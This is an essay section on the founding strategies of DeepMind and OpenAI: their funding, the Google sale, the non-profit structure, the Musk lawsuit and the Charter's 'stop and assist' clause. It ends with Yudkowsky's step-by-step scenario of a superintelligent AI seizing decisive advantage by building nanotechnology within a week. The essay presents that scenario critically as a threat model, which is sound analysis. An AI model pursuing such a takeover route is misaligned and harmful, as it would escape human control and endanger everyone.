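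Hassabis had been a child chess prodigy and was designing video games professionally at 16. His own studio, Elixir, spent years on a political simulation with hundreds of characters, each with its own personality, but computers of the time could not run it. The pared-down version disappointed, and the studio soon closed. According to the blog Millicosm's review of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), writing rules for game characters had convinced Hassabis that such rules would never lead to powerful AI. He took a doctorate in neuroscience to study how brains work without them.

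Suleyman was more interested in practical problems, such as what nurses needed from their pagers, and never really believed in superintelligence. Legg, the founder who came from the earlier groups, had believed in it for years.

### What Legg took from the earlier groups

Legg first came across the idea of AGI in a 2000 talk by Yudkowsky, according to *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, an essay on the Singularity Institute's old strategy. His work at Webmind soon became another source for the idea. He later took a doctorate at a Swiss AI institute with a thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), and won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

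Legg and Marcus Hutter, with whom he worked on the theory, had defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They wrote this as a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simpler environments count for more.

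Suppose there are only three environments, with programs 1, 2 and 3 bits long and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist with a perfect score in the second environment and zero in the others has an intelligence of 0.25. An agent that scores 0.6 in all three has an intelligence of 0.525.

Nobody can calculate the exact sum, because no program can work out K for every environment. But the definition suggests a rough test of giving one agent many different tasks and seeing how well it does. The definition doesn't consider whether the rewards are for anything good, so an agent that is very intelligent by this measure could still be very dangerous.

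Legg took that danger seriously. On Halloween 2009 he gave a talk to about 50 people in London, and the last slide was a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s, according to *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009). Legg's view of the risk was fairly close to the Singularity Institute's, but he disagreed about what to do. He had already told Yudkowsky that solving Friendliness first would probably mean losing the race. In 2009 he added that relying on a single, centrally coordinated project to find a provably correct design was "betting on one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that".

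He suggested something more like a venture-capital firm for AGI. A parent organisation would back several promising teams and replace those that made no progress with teams that had new ideas. Meanwhile, it would develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team began making serious progress, the priority would become making that team's design as safe as possible. He and his co-founders instead started a single company, but the idea of doing most of the safety work late, on a real design, is important for understanding what they planned to do with a lead.

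### Thiel, Musk and Tallinn

The Singularity Institute also helped DeepMind find its first major investor. Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Peter Thiel. Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess and said he had spent a year preparing for the meeting. He told Thiel that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces have the same value. This persuaded Thiel to meet all three founders the next day. He later invested about $2.25 million, according to Business Insider, which cites the *New York Times*.

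This was about four and a half times what the Singularity Institute spent in a year. Yudkowsky's part in it is rather surprising, given his own institute's insistence on proof of safety. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* reports that there seems to be no online explanation of why he made the introduction. A reader commenting on the essay guessed that Hassabis did not see the institute as a competitor and expected it to fail to build anything powerful.

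Thiel liked the investment partly because hardly anyone else wanted to make it. By late 2012 he was unwilling to invest more because he found DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history.

Two of the other investors were worried about AI. Elon Musk bought a small stake and said in 2014 that he did it to keep an eye on the technology rather than to make money. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who put the chance of an AGI disaster in double digits, invested through his fund in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. Investing let Musk and Tallinn find out what DeepMind was doing and argue with the founders, but their shares were too small for them to stop anything it did. LittleSis, a database of business connections, also lists Scott Banister and Horizons Ventures as owners but doesn't give the amounts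 they invested.

Thiel's Founders Fund had the largest known stake in DeepMind. Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* reports that at the time of the sale to Google, the fund held 4,490,487 of the 16,406,358 shares (27.4%) and Hassabis held 3,435,605 (20.9%). At a price of $600 million, the fund's shares were worth about $164 million. So DeepMind's largest known shareholder was unwilling to keep funding research but could make a lot of money from a sale.

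### Learning from the score

Yudkowsky's seed AI would have started from its programmers' detailed design and then rewritten its own code. DeepMind's programmers instead wrote a general learning procedure and let the agent discover how to play each game. They combined *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries actions and learns from the resulting rewards, with a neural network that could interpret images.

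For the old Atari video games, the method worked roughly like this:

1. The network receives the last few images on the screen. Nobody tells it what a ball or a bat is.
2. For each possible move of the joystick, it estimates how many points the agent will eventually get if it makes that move and plays well afterwards.
3. The agent usually makes the move with the highest estimate, but sometimes makes a random one to see what happens.
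4. The program compares the old estimate with a better-informed one, which consists of the points the agent has just scored plus the network's estimate for the best next move, slightly reduced because it lies in the future.
5. It adjusts the network to make the difference smaller, and repeats this millions of times.

For example, suppose the network estimates that moving left is worth 10 points. The agent moves left, scores 1 point, and reaches a position whose best move the network values at 12. If future points count for 99% of immediate ones, the new estimate is 1 + 0.99 × 12, or 12.88, so the program raises its estimate for moving left.

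DeepMind published its first results in December 2013 and showed its agent playing Breakout, a game in which the player knocks down a wall with a ball. The agent used the same procedure for seven games and did better than an expert human at three of them. But it learned each game from scratch, so being good at one did not help it with another.

"Games are just our training domain," Hassabis says in O'Reilly's *Chapter 8. DEMIS HASSABIS*, an extract from a book of interviews. A game gives an immediate score, a computer can play it thousands of times a day, and mistakes do no harm. EURISKO had much the same advantages when it succeeded at a naval war game in 1981, but that success did not lead to general intelligence. DeepMind had better reasons to expect progress, because its agents started from the raw picture and, unlike EURISKO, did not need a person to cull their ideas every morning, but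 most problems outside games have no reliable score.

DeepMind's Go program beat the European champion in October 2015, and a later version learned entirely by playing against itself. The company eventually applied its methods outside games with AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. Scientists had measured too few shapes for ordinary machine learning, so DeepMind's researchers added an enormous number of sequences whose shapes hadn't been measured. These helped because when two distant parts of a sequence tend to mutate together in related organisms, they are probably close together in the folded protein. Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for this work. AlphaFold is also the best evidence for the founders' claim that AI could solve other problems, though it is a specialised program and not a general intelligence.

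### Legg's 2011 interview

In a written interview on LessWrong in 2011, a year after DeepMind was founded, Legg gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no global catastrophe intervened. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease a close second. He put the chance that badly made AI would cause human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

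Few founders say this about their own product. Legg started the company despite the danger, evidently because he thought other people would build AGI anyway and that a worried developer was better than an unworried one. This reasoning works only if the worried developer does something different with the technology and starting the company does not bring the danger forward by much.

He was less confident about an intelligence explosion than Good or Yudkowsky. He suspected that the people who understood a human-level AI would first scale it up until it was significantly superhuman, and that it would then start to improve itself. This self-improvement could be very fast, or it could be impossible because even ideal algorithms might get strongly diminishing returns from extra computing power. In his view, being first mattered even without a seed AI, since a team with a human-level AI and enough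 computers could get well ahead on its own.

The interviewer also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before building it. Legg called this a chicken-and-egg problem. He said researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so abstract analysis of its safety was bound to be "very shaky". One reader objected that understanding AGI is not the same as building it, and that researchers could prove a family of designs safe and then explore only those designs. Legg replied that this would be a good policy if anyone knew how to do it, but the proofs would probably be out of date if the successful design came from outside the family, and he had no idea which design would succeed.

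He thought people were giving the risk too little attention, but he worried that when they gave it more, large companies or governments might panic in secret and start an arms race.

### Getting ahead, then turning to safety

In a passage quoted in the LessWrong *Book review*, Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd" but shared the assumption that a "singleton" offered the best chance of safe AI. The word here seems to mean a single project without serious rivals, rather than the world order it meant for Bostrom. Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre to concentrate on building safe superintelligence. He took the idea partly from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and partly from *Ender's Game*, a novel about a child prodigy who trains in space with other gifted children and saves the world.

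Combined with Legg's proposal of 2009, this gives a strategy along the following lines:

1. One organisation gathers the best researchers and gets ahead of everyone else.
2. It works on general ideas about safety in the background.
3. When one of its designs begins to look like AGI, it makes the safety of that design its main concern, even if progress slows.
4. Outstanding scientists finish the work together, away from commercial pressure.

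This strategy has an advantage over the Singularity Institute's approach because the people doing the safety work would have something to test. It also avoids the objection to Goertzel's open development, because it doesn't give the results to reckless competitors. But the third step works only if the organisation has a lead longer than the safety work takes, knows when to start that work, and has an owner who will let it slow down.

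Suppose the safety work takes two years. A leader three years ahead of its nearest rival can finish the work and still be first, but a leader one year ahead has to cut it short or let the rival overtake it. The leader can also waste its lead by slowing down too soon. Four six-month pauses for false alarms would use up a two-year lead.

Legg's forecast shows how hard it would be to choose when to slow down. He put the chance that human-level AI would exist by 2018 at 10%, and his median forecast was 2028. If DeepMind had slowed down in 2018, it would have had to wait at least ten years on that median forecast, but if it had planned to slow down in 2028, there would have been an even chance that it was too late.

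The company could watch for signs of progress instead of relying on predicted dates. When the 2011 interviewer asked for a milestone that would mean human-level AI was less than five years away, Legg suggested a machine that learned to play a very wide range of games from what it saw and transferred its understanding between them. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 did better than an average human on all 57 games in a standard Atari collection, but it learned each game separately. In 2022 a single DeepMind network called Gato played many Atari games, described pictures and controlled a robot arm, but it had mostly learned by copying examples and showed little sign of applying what it learned in one game to another.

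The machine Legg described either appeared in 2022 or had still not appeared, depending on how strictly one reads his answer. His milestone was reasonable, and he offered it cautiously ("we'll be getting close"), but it was too vague for a company to use in deciding when to stop competing.

### Why the founders sold

DeepMind needed more and more money because other companies were competing for the same researchers, which drove up salaries. Hassabis spent about half his time in California looking for investors, which he hated. Musk, an investor who wanted to keep AI safe, tried to buy the company. He had also boasted about his stake to Google's co-founder Larry Page, which helped start the bidding that ended with Google buying DeepMind.

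Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis turned the offer down because Mark Zuckerberg did not seem to see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. He chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. The sale went through in January 2014. Pulse puts the price at about $600 million, while ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up* gives an estimate of $650 million.

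The LessWrong review points out that OpenAI and Anthropic later raised enough money without selling themselves outright, so independence was possible, though hard. But they did so after AI had become much more impressive, and both still came to depend on large technology companies for computing power. In 2013 DeepMind had no product and its main backer had lost interest. If the founders had refused to sell, they might have kept control of the company but lacked the money to lead the field.

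### The ethics board and the talks about independence

Hassabis did not fully trust Google with what could become the most powerful technology in history, and he bargained for autonomy as well as money. Google agreed to an ethics and safety board to oversee how it used DeepMind's AI. Suleyman was the founder who pushed hardest for the board.

Hassabis invited Musk to join the board, partly to soothe his feelings about the failed bid. The board met at Musk's company SpaceX, and the investor Reid Hoffman also came. Musk and Hoffman then backed OpenAI, which launched in December 2015 as a rival to Google. Mallaby describes Hassabis as angry because he believed they had heard DeepMind's plans and then used them to double-cross him. This is mostly Hassabis's side of the story, and Musk had already been saying that he didn't trust Google with AI.

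The board would have had a problem even without any betrayal, because outsiders cannot supervise an AI project unless they know its plans, and those who understand AI and care about it are often the most likely to start their own project. Legally binding secrecy could help, but board members could still decide from what they heard that the project needed competition.

The founders then spent several years negotiating for a separate legal structure. One idea was to use a structure normally used by non-profit organisations, arguing that no single company should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021. By then the founders had little to bargain with beyond a threat to leave, because Google already owned DeepMind and paid for its computers.

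Google's leadership had also changed. Its founders, who had understood what DeepMind was for, had stepped back from running the company. Mallaby describes considerable tension around 2017 between Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, who was more concerned with the near future. An informal understanding about AGI was therefore of limited use, because the people who had reached it might not be in charge when AGI arrived. The Millicosm *Book Review* calls the oversight plan "a complete failure" and says the committee no longer exists and DeepMind sells military technology to the government. A binding legal structure might have lasted longer, but DeepMind would have had to insist on one before the sale.

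### Losing the lead

For several years after the sale, DeepMind was probably ahead in the kind of AI it cared about. But around 2019 it underestimated how much language models would improve with more data and computing power. Hassabis and his colleagues looked down on OpenAI's work as brute-force engineering, according to Mallaby, and DeepMind fell behind for a while.

In late 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that quickly became extremely popular. According to the LessWrong review, OpenAI had hurried because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Five months later Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime", and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn". DeepMind's strategy was meant to let it decide when everyone slowed down, but Google now felt it had to speed up in response to OpenAI.

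In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind. The merger brought together two of the leading groups, as Hassabis had once hoped to do, but inside a company that was trying to catch up with its competitors. Hassabis led the new organisation and had far more staff and computing power than DeepMind's founders could have obtained on their own. But he also became responsible for keeping Google's products competitive, so any slowdown for safety would have directly hurt the business he was running.

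The reviewers disagree about what went wrong. The Millicosm review argues that Hassabis never acted as if he thought the Singularity was near. If he had, it says, he would have put more into programs that write code, which could have sped up AI research, and less into subjects such as quantum chemistry. The LessWrong review similarly complains that he tried to be Einstein and Ender at once. On this view, DeepMind was less committed to being first than its strategy required.

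There was a reasonable case for his choices. Nobody knew which method would lead to AGI, and a laboratory that studies many methods is better prepared if the popular one stops working. But it also has less money and attention for the method that currently works best, which makes it harder to stay ahead on that method.

In June 2026 Hassabis said at Stanford GSB that the broad outlines of the founding plan had gone "unbelievably well, perhaps". On 5 August he stepped down as chief executive to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026) reported that several prominent executives had left in recent months and that a new version of Gemini, Google's main AI model, had missed its planned June launch.

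Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over. Pichai wrote in his memo to employees, quoted by ITPro, that Hassabis had described people as "standing in the foothills of the singularity" and would now concentrate on shaping the future of AGI. Hassabis may have more time in his new job to persuade governments and other companies to be careful. But he gave up day-to-day control of the laboratory around the time that, by his own account, the last stage of the plan was getting close.

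## OpenAI: a non-profit founded so that no single company would be first

Sam Altman, who ran the start-up funder Y Combinator, and Elon Musk began planning OpenAI in 2015, the year after Google bought DeepMind. They expected somebody to build superhuman AI, thought Google was ahead, and wanted another group to build it first. They also promised to spread the technology as widely as possible. Over the next three years they found it hard to do both.

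### "Someone other than Google"

Before founding OpenAI, Altman (2015) wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill every human in the universe. In *Technology predictions*, he listed experts' famous mistakes, such as Ernest Rutherford's 1933 remark that atomic power was "moonshine". He ended the list with the view that superhuman machine intelligence is "prima facie ridiculous", which he credited to "many otherwise smart people, 2015".

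Musk later sued Altman, and many of the founders' emails became public as a result. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk that people could "almost definitely not" stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI that might attract many of the 50 or so best researchers. A non-profit would hold the technology on behalf of the world. The argument went roughly as follows:

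1. Nobody can prevent the development of superhuman AI.
2. It could be extremely dangerous, and whoever builds it first may have great power over everyone else.
3. Google is ahead.
4. A group with better motives should therefore overtake Google.

Shane Legg had started DeepMind for much the same reason, but by the time OpenAI was founded, people with similar worries wanted to beat DeepMind. Both arguments work only if the new group behaves better than its rivals and does not make everyone hurry.

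Musk mainly cited what he called DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy" as evidence that OpenAI would behave better. Demis Hassabis did hope for a single leading project, but for the sake of safety. The two labs began competing for researchers immediately. Altman heard on the day OpenAI launched that DeepMind was about to make his researchers "massive counteroffers", and the next day OpenAI raised each founding researcher's salary from $175,000 to $275,000.

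### First, or shared

In June 2015 Altman described the mission to Musk as creating "the first general AI" and using it for "individual empowerment", which he considered the safest version of the future. He suggested a board of five: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Although the plan was meant to spread power widely, these five would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when the answer was not obvious. Musk agreed to all of it.

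The public announcement on 11 December did not mention being first. OpenAI (2015) described a non-profit that would try to benefit humanity as a whole without having to make money, and wanted AI to be "an extension of individual human wills" and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The copy in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) instead has "as is possible safely", which would allow distribution to be limited for safety. It isn't clear which wording came first. Greg Brockman, who became chief technology officer, had told Musk that he wanted people to talk about humanity winning rather than any particular company. But on launch day, Musk told the researchers that if they hired well and had the right direction, "OpenAI will prevail".

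Brockman gave the main case for wide distribution in March 2016, in draft answers to a fact-checker at *Wired*. He wrote that if many AI agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. Whether they could depends on how much harder it is to defend than to attack. A group of 999 AIs could stop one equally capable AI from causing destruction if defence took ten times as much effort as attack, but not if it took 2,000 times as much. Drexler had expected attack to be much easier than defence with replicators, and the emails contain no argument that AI would be different.

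Sharing research also makes it harder to overtake a richer rival. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI makes 10 useful discoveries a year and Google makes 30, of which Google publishes 10. If OpenAI keeps its own discoveries secret, it has 20 to work with and Google has 30. If OpenAI publishes everything, it still has 20 but Google has 40, so Google's advantage doubles.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, made the same point to Musk in January 2018. He said that a laboratory that did open research but could not seriously compete might be "making things worse", because Google could copy any advance and apply it on a much larger scale.

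### "Less open"

By then the founders had accepted in private that they would not always publish. A few days after the launch, the Slate Star Codex post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) compared OpenAI's plan to sending every household instructions for a simple nuclear bomb that would usually blow up half the world if its maker made any mistake. On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court documents sent Musk the post and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders.

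Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, answered within the hour. He thought the argument relied on a hard takeoff. If one happened, and a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build an unsafe one. He did not dispute either condition, and said it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup".

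Nobody in the exchange estimated how likely a hard takeoff was, but if they took the possibility seriously, Sutskever's answer solves only part of the problem. Secrecy keeps the last steps away from a reckless outsider, but if OpenAI is ahead when the takeoff starts, it also leaves OpenAI as the only one with a superhuman AI. Everyone else then has to rely on OpenAI's promise to share the benefits, which they could lose if it changes its mind, and they lack the power over what happens that running an AI themselves would give them.

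OpenAI would also have had to know when to stop publishing, because it could not take back anything it had already published. In July 2017 Sutskever thought there might be a real chance of AGI in six to eight years, so a laboratory that wanted to stop two years before AGI would have had to choose a date between 2021 and 2023.

The founders made some of this public. Brockman told *Wired* that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately, and by 2018 OpenAI was publicly predicting that it would publish less. Bostrom's analysis of openness, from the same year as the exchange, also favoured more openness in the short term than near the end of AI development. However, Bostrom was trying to work out what was safe, while Sutskever favoured openness at first because it helped OpenAI hire people.

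### A billion dollars and the cost of computing

Fortune (2015) reported that OpenAI's backers had donated $1 billion, and that OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it over the next few years. The backers included Musk, Altman, Peter Thiel, Reid Hoffman and Amazon's cloud-computing business. Musk had chosen the figure three weeks earlier. He told Brockman that they needed a much bigger number than $100 million to avoid "sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide.

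The non-profit received far less than the $1 billion. By OpenAI's own account, which Fortune (2024) reported, Musk gave under $45 million and other donors gave over $90 million, for a total of roughly $135 million. Musk later put his contribution at $38 million. Taken literally, his promise to Brockman would have left him owing most of the shortfall.

At first the shortfall did not matter much. In February 2016 Sutskever thought that OpenAI needed ideas, and therefore talented people, more than large clusters of computers. By June 2017 he had changed his mind. A large cluster used to let a company run many experiments but not speed up a single big one, so a university group could keep up with Google. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of processors to run an experiment a hundred times larger in about the same time. He estimated that the smallest competitive cluster was now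 10 to 100 times bigger.

The founders' estimates of what they needed rose quickly:

| Date | Estimate | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | $12 million, plus $5–6 million in running costs for a year | Increasing OpenAI's cluster from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 |
| July 2017 | Less than $10 billion | All the hardware needed to build AGI |
| August 2017 | $200 million to $1 billion | First investment in a proposed company |
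| December 2018 | "Billions per year" | Staying relevant beside Google, in Musk's opinion |
| March 2019 | "Many billions" over the coming years | Cloud computing, staff and supercomputers |

Sutskever also wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to chips made by Cerebras. Exclusive access to the best chips might have been a good way to overtake Google, but it is the opposite of distributing AI broadly and evenly.

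### Who would control the winner

In the summer of 2017 the founders discussed turning OpenAI into a company, which could raise money from investors. Brockman reported that Musk wanted 50 to 60% of the shares. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", although he expected this to change quickly as the board grew to about 16 people. He wanted at least a quarter of the influence on that board.

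On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they could not accept the proposed structure because it would let him become a dictator if he chose to. They reminded him that OpenAI was supposed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", and said they shared his worry that Hassabis might create one. Musk had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but they told him the negotiations had shown that absolute control was extremely important to him. They also asked Altman whether AGI was really his main motivation and why he cared so much about being chief executive.

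Their reasoning undermines the argument for founding OpenAI. If the first group to build AGI may gain enormous power, good intentions at the start are not enough, because the group's leaders may change their minds once they are close to winning. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He told them either to leave and start something on their own or to continue with OpenAI as a non-profit, and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying.

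Altman kept the non-profit but continued to look for a way to raise more money. The founders considered selling digital tokens but dropped the idea. Karpathy and Musk favoured attaching OpenAI to Tesla and using Tesla's revenue, but Musk left the board in February 2018 instead. That December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant at 0% unless it changed dramatically. "Unfortunately, humanity's future is in the hands of Demis," he wrote. That line was partly blacked out in the first published copies, but The Tech Emails Files gives it in full.

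In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm. In a draft of the announcement, it wrote that it did so because spending on computing was growing exponentially and it had not been able to raise enough as a non-profit. It limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in, and the non-profit would own everything beyond that. Microsoft soon invested $1 billion, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*. The non-profit's board controlled the company, and only members without a financial stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

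The cap would matter only if OpenAI became extremely successful, so it did little to protect the mission before then. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the arrangement with a more conventional company, and the non-profit owns about a quarter of it.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity", and that he had given his $38 million for non-profit research, as NewsX's *Elon Musk Loses OpenAI Trial To Sam Altman* reports. OpenAI answered that Musk had agreed in 2017 that it needed to become a for-profit company. It said he simply wanted to run it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI published more of Elon Musk's emails*.

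*OpenAI Email Archives* contains evidence for both sides. Musk suggested an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit in November 2015, before OpenAI existed. In July 2017 Brockman told Shivon Zilis, who often carried messages between him and Musk, that Musk thought the non-profit had been right early on but might not be any longer. On the other hand, the founders raised money for an organisation they publicly described as free from any need for financial return. When the negotiations failed, Musk told them to keep OpenAI a non-profit, and Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about that structure.

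The founders seem to have seen the non-profit as a way to gain trust and attract researchers, and by mid-2017 none of the four treated it as permanent. This weakens Musk's claim that the others betrayed a promise he had always taken seriously. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that donors and the public were promised a charity, since they had not seen the emails.

The court did not decide which reading was right, because a nine-person advisory jury in Oakland unanimously found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. The jury deliberated for less than two hours. The time limit was three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Musk had asked for $150 billion, Altman's removal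 and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring. He called the ruling a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. OpenAI's lawyer said the ruling confirmed that the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor".

### The promise to stop and assist

In January 2018 Brockman had written to Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI must not be willing to destroy the world in a close race. Three months later, in its Charter, OpenAI turned this into a commitment. It was worried that the late stages of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions. If another project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would therefore stop competing with it and start assisting it. The commitment has several conditions:

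- The other project must be "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious".
- It must come close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.
- A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".
- OpenAI would work out the details case by case.

This clause could help a good deal. Suppose a careful project is six months ahead of OpenAI and eighteen months ahead of everyone else, and needs a year to make its AI safe. If OpenAI keeps competing, the project has to cut its safety work short or lose its lead, but if OpenAI stops, the project has time to finish. DeepMind had hoped to build a lead and use it for safety work, while under this clause OpenAI would give a lead to someone else. Other companies would also have a reason to be careful, since they might get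 OpenAI's help.

However, the conditions leave OpenAI a lot of discretion. It has to judge whether a competitor has good values, and it can keep competing if it decides the competitor doesn't. The trigger is also unclear in a close race, which is when companies are most likely to skip precautions. If OpenAI gives a rival a 55% chance of success within two years and itself 50%, the rival passes the numerical test, but it is hard to say which company will succeed first. The promise also binds only OpenAI, so if OpenAI is slightly ahead, no company has to stop.

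To invoke the clause, OpenAI would have to identify such a project, stop developing competing systems, and give the project real help, such as staff, research or computing power. Pausing its own training or cooperating in ordinary ways would not be enough. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* describes a plan for ordinary cooperation, under which the two companies would have kept competing. OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the clause.

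Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, thought the company had undermined the clause almost at once, according to an April 2026 *New Yorker* article quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. Amodei reportedly made preserving the commitment his top safety demand during the negotiations with Microsoft, and Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. He said that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". Altman reportedly denied that the provision existed when Amodei confronted him. Amodei read it aloud and eventually made a colleague confirm to Altman that it was there. Altman says he does not remember this. A veto over mergers would still let OpenAI stop competing or give some kinds of help, but in 2019 OpenAI had described itself as willing to merge to avoid a race.

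It is uncertain how much of the promise remains in 2026. On 26 April, Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI in *Our principles* and did not include the promise. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) interpreted the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer competitor. But Altman did not say he was repealing the Charter, and he promised to be open about when and why OpenAI's principles changed. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website on 24 June with the clause intact, so the commitment seems to have formally survived at least until then.

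The closest item in Altman's list is much weaker. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He doesn't say what would trigger such a period, and OpenAI could do all of this and still try to finish first.

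## Would the first to build it decide the outcome?

OpenAI promised in its Charter to stop competing with a careful project that was about to build AGI first. Few of the other early organisations had planned for falling behind, though they had thought hard about who should build the first superhuman AI and what to do with a lead.

| Organisation | Who should be first | What a lead is for | Open or closed work | What to do if behind |
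|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight Institute (Drexler's plan of 1986) | An alliance of democracies | Building defences before anyone else has assemblers | Secret designs, with safe versions for everyone | No clear plan. Drexler feared that the democracies might panic |
| Singularity University (Kurzweil) | Hardly matters | Very little, since everyone keeps upgrading | Courses for paying students | Keep learning and upgrading |
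| Singularity Institute, 2000 | Anyone who beats nanotechnological weapons | Disarming governments | Open-source for eight months, then private | Survive in space stations and build a seed AI for faster computers |
| Singularity Institute, about 2001–2013 | A team with a Friendly design | Preventing an unfriendly AI | Published theory, but held back work that might speed up AGI | No way to stop a careless rival |
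| MIRI since 2024 | Nobody | Nothing, because the leader would lose control too | Public campaigning | Stop everyone by international agreement |
| Goertzel's OpenCog | An open community | Possibly running an AI nanny | Open code | No separate plan, though anyone could build on the code |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Preferably a joint project for all humanity | Time for precautions | Open about safety and goals, more cautious about code | Influence whoever is ahead |
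| DeepMind | One project of elite scientists | Making a real design safe before finishing it | Published research, with a secluded final stage | Catch up, as Google tried to do in 2023 |
| OpenAI | A group other than Google | Spreading AI widely | Open at first, less so near the end | Stop competing and assist, under certain conditions |

Nearly every row relies on the claim that the first group, or its machine, will have far more power than anyone else. Kurzweil is the main exception. Yudkowsky, Hassabis and Altman all took the claim seriously but drew different conclusions about strategy. If it is false, there is much less reason to race, and a careless project that finishes first is much less dangerous to everyone else.

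### Yudkowsky's first-mover effect

Yudkowsky argued for the claim in a chapter he wrote around 2005 for a book on global catastrophic risks, which Bostrom co-edited and which came out in 2008. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. An AI reaches some key threshold, such as the point where its self-improvements are large enough to keep the process going. Its intelligence then rises sharply.
2. It thinks much faster than people do. At a millionfold speed-up, it gets about 19,000 years of thinking done in a week.
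3. It uses this time to find a fast way of acting on the physical world. For example, it works out how proteins fold, orders custom-made molecules by courier, and uses simple protein machinery to build molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky imagined this taking about a week.
4. From then on, events happen on the AI's timescale, and people are too slow to respond.
5. If this AI is unfriendly, it can kill everyone. If it is Friendly, it can prevent a hostile AI from arising or doing harm.

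Yudkowsky called this a *first-mover effect*, meaning that the future depends mainly on the makeup of whichever mind first crosses the threshold. The idea is close to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, but it emphasises how the first mind works rather than who owns it.

The third step is the most speculative. In 2000 Yudkowsky had wanted a nanotechnology laboratory in the institute's basement, but he now thought an AI could use a courier service instead. He admitted that he had made the scenario up. He argued that a superintelligence could try many routes, would need only one to work, and might well find a better one than he could. This is reasonable, but it makes the claim very hard to test. For instance, although AlphaFold has since made great progress on protein folding without leading to molecular machinery, this doesn't refute the claim, because AlphaFold cannot do the rest of the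 plan.

His evidence for the first step was the human species. Chimpanzees differ only slightly from people in evolutionary terms, yet people have all the technology because their ancestors crossed a few thresholds a little earlier. This is a real example of a first-mover effect, but it is a single case and took far longer than a week.

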